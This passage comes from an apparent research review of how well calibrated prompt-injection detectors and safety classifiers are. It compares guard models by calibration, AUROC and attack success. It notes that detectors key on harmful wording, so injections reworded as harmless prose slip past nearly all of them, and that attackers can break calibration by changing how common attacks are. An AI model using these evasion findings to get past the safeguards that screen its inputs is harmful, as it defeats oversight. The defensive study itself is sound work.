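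| Method | Brier | ECE | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 53.8% |
| Stated confidence | 0.152 | 0.169 | not tested |
| P(True) | 0.256 | 0.260 | not tested |
| Qwen3Guard-stream | 0.115 | 0.098 | 16.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.152 | 0.154 | 10.8% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.401 | 0.420 | 3.7% |
| ProbGuard | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.8% |

ProbGuard was the best calibrated method and stopped the most attacks, but the other methods' results don't support a general link between calibration and stopping attacks. Llama-Guard3 had more than three times the Brier score of Qwen3Guard-stream, where lower is better, but let through less than a quarter as many attacks. Of the ten existing systems in the attack test, the two with the best Brier scores here, Qwen3Guard-stream and ShieldGemma, stopped the fewest attacks on these requests.

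ProbGuard's calibration scores also benefit from the set-up. The same automatic judge supplied its training targets and the test targets, while the other systems had learned from different labels. The Brier score here compares each prediction with a share of continuations instead of a single outcome of 0 or 1, so it can come much closer to zero than the Brier scores for ordinary questions. The attack test contained only harmful requests, so it does not measure how many harmless replies each system would have stopped.

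### Detectors when the attacks change

Prompt-injection detectors are usually small classifiers that give each input a probability of being an attack. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the threshold of each of three detectors to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary prompts, then kept the thresholds fixed as the attacks changed. The detectors missed 1% to 14% of jailbreak prompts, but they missed 69% to 97% of the attacks in which emails and tables hid instructions that changed the model's behaviour but had no harmful content, such as an order to answer in another language.

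The detectors seem to react to harmful wording rather than to the presence of a planted instruction. One of them, ProtectAI-v2, gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.523 when they appeared alone and 0.070 when they appeared inside an ordinary document. An attacker can exploit this without access to a detector's internals. When Biswas used a program to rewrite injections as harmless-looking prose, the detectors missed nearly all of them.

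A low overall expected calibration error (ECE) is possible even when a model gives attacks very low scores. On one test set for hidden instructions, Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062, but on the attacks alone its scores fell short of 1 by an average of 0.907. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so this gap adds about 0.065 to an average over all inputs.

The large gap on attacks alone shows only that the attacks got low scores. It doesn't measure calibration, although Biswas says it does. A detector that gave every input in this set a score of 0.07, the share of attacks, would be almost perfectly calibrated overall, but its gap on attacks would be 0.93. Despite its low scores, Prompt-Guard-2 ranked these attacks well, with an AUROC of 0.894. At its threshold of 0.004, it caught 78% of them but also flagged 14.5% of the ordinary documents.

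Biswas's main result, that the detectors were on average at least 99% confident that the attacks they missed were safe, also needs careful interpretation. The detectors missed an attack only when its score fell below a threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack therefore had a score near zero, so the detector's confidence that it was safe had to be above 97%, whatever the type of attack.

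Attackers also control how common attacks are, and a calibrated probability depends on that. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated when one input in 100 is an attack, and it gives some input a score of 0.10, or odds of 1:9. If half of all inputs become attacks, the prior odds rise from 1:99 to 1:1, a factor of 99. The odds for this input rise by the same factor, to 11:1, so the right score is now 0.92. The detector still gives 0.10, so it is miscalibrated, even though its ability to tell attacks from normal inputs has not changed.

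### Good ranking and a useless threshold

AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, so a developer might prefer it if calibration is so fragile. But it averages over every possible threshold, and the developer of a working system has to choose one that does not block too many normal inputs.

Suppose a gate stops answers with low confidence. Of 100 normal answers, 90 have a confidence of 0.99 and ten have 0.60. Every answer produced under attack has 0.73. A randomly chosen normal answer has higher confidence than an attacked one 90% of the time, so AUROC is 0.90. To stop the attacked answers, the threshold has to be above 0.73, which also stops the ten normal answers at 0.60, a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the developer can tolerate only 5%, the gate can't stop any of the attacked answers.

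Conversely, confidence can detect many attacks even when its AUROC is low. If every normal answer has a confidence of 0.80 and the attacked answers are split evenly between 0.30 and 0.90, AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. Yet flagging answers with confidence below 0.50 catches half the attacks with no false alarms.

Biswas measured a similar failure in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that judged whether inputs contained an injection. On the hidden instructions that changed a model's behaviour, the judge had an AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the attacks at its fixed threshold. Biswas blames where the threshold was set. That is at least partly right, since the judge flagged only 0.1% of normal documents at that threshold, which could have been stricter. But an AUROC of 0.909 does not guarantee that any threshold would have caught most attacks without flagging too many normal documents.

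*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. The eBay researchers tested four detectors on 47,611 inputs, 88% of them attacks. TypeSafe's model Jev was trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities. GPT-5.5 stated its probabilities as text. The table shows how many attacks each detector caught when it could flag at most 1% of harmless inputs.

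| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 8.4% | 0.221 | 0.269 |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 0.541 | not tested |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.757 | 1.2% | 0.821 | 0.571 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.714 | 0.9% | 0.801 | 0.607 |

GPT-5.5 had the best AUROC and calibration but caught fewer attacks than Jev, and neither was close to dependable as an automatic filter at that false-alarm rate. Temperature scaling made GPT-5.5's ECE slightly worse because the temperature was fitted on a different mix of inputs. It greatly improved the larger Prompt Guard's ECE, but at a threshold of 0.5 that detector missed the same 39,119 attacks before and after scaling. The high ECEs partly reflect the unusual share of attacks in the test data, so they are a poor guide to calibration in normal traffic.

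### Passing uncertain inputs to a reviewer

A system can also allow inputs that look safe, block those that look like attacks, and send the uncertain ones to a reviewer. Lan and colleagues tested this arrangement with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, set to be very suspicious. In an earlier calibration test, the reviewer had missed no attacks but rejected 98.6% of harmless inputs.

To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send about 92% of all inputs to the reviewer, whichever of the other three detectors made the first decision. It still blocked between 41% and 46% of harmless inputs. Human reviewers might make fewer mistakes, but they would have to read the same share of inputs. That share would probably be different in ordinary traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

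Calibration can still help a developer choose a threshold. If blocking a harmless input costs B and missing an attack costs M, and no reviewer is available, the system should block an input when its probability of being an attack is above

B / (B + M)

Lan and colleagues illustrate the formula with losses of 1 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed attack, which put the threshold just under 1%. This threshold is right only if one in 100 inputs with a score of 1% is an attack. If the attacks change, the formula still gives a threshold, but it may be wrong.

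The ProbGuard experiments come closest to testing whether calibrated self-critique resists attacks better than uncalibrated self-critique. They measured the calibration of stated confidence and P(True), but left both out of the attack test and did not tune the attacks against each defence. A direct test would give the same model the same critique prompt with and without calibration, at the same rate of wrongful refusals. The attacker could adapt to each version, including by changing the confidence score. Corrections such as temperature scaling preserve the ranking of the scores, so both versions would block the same inputs at that rate. Only a method that changes the ranking, such as training on attacks, could block more attacks without more wrongful refusals.
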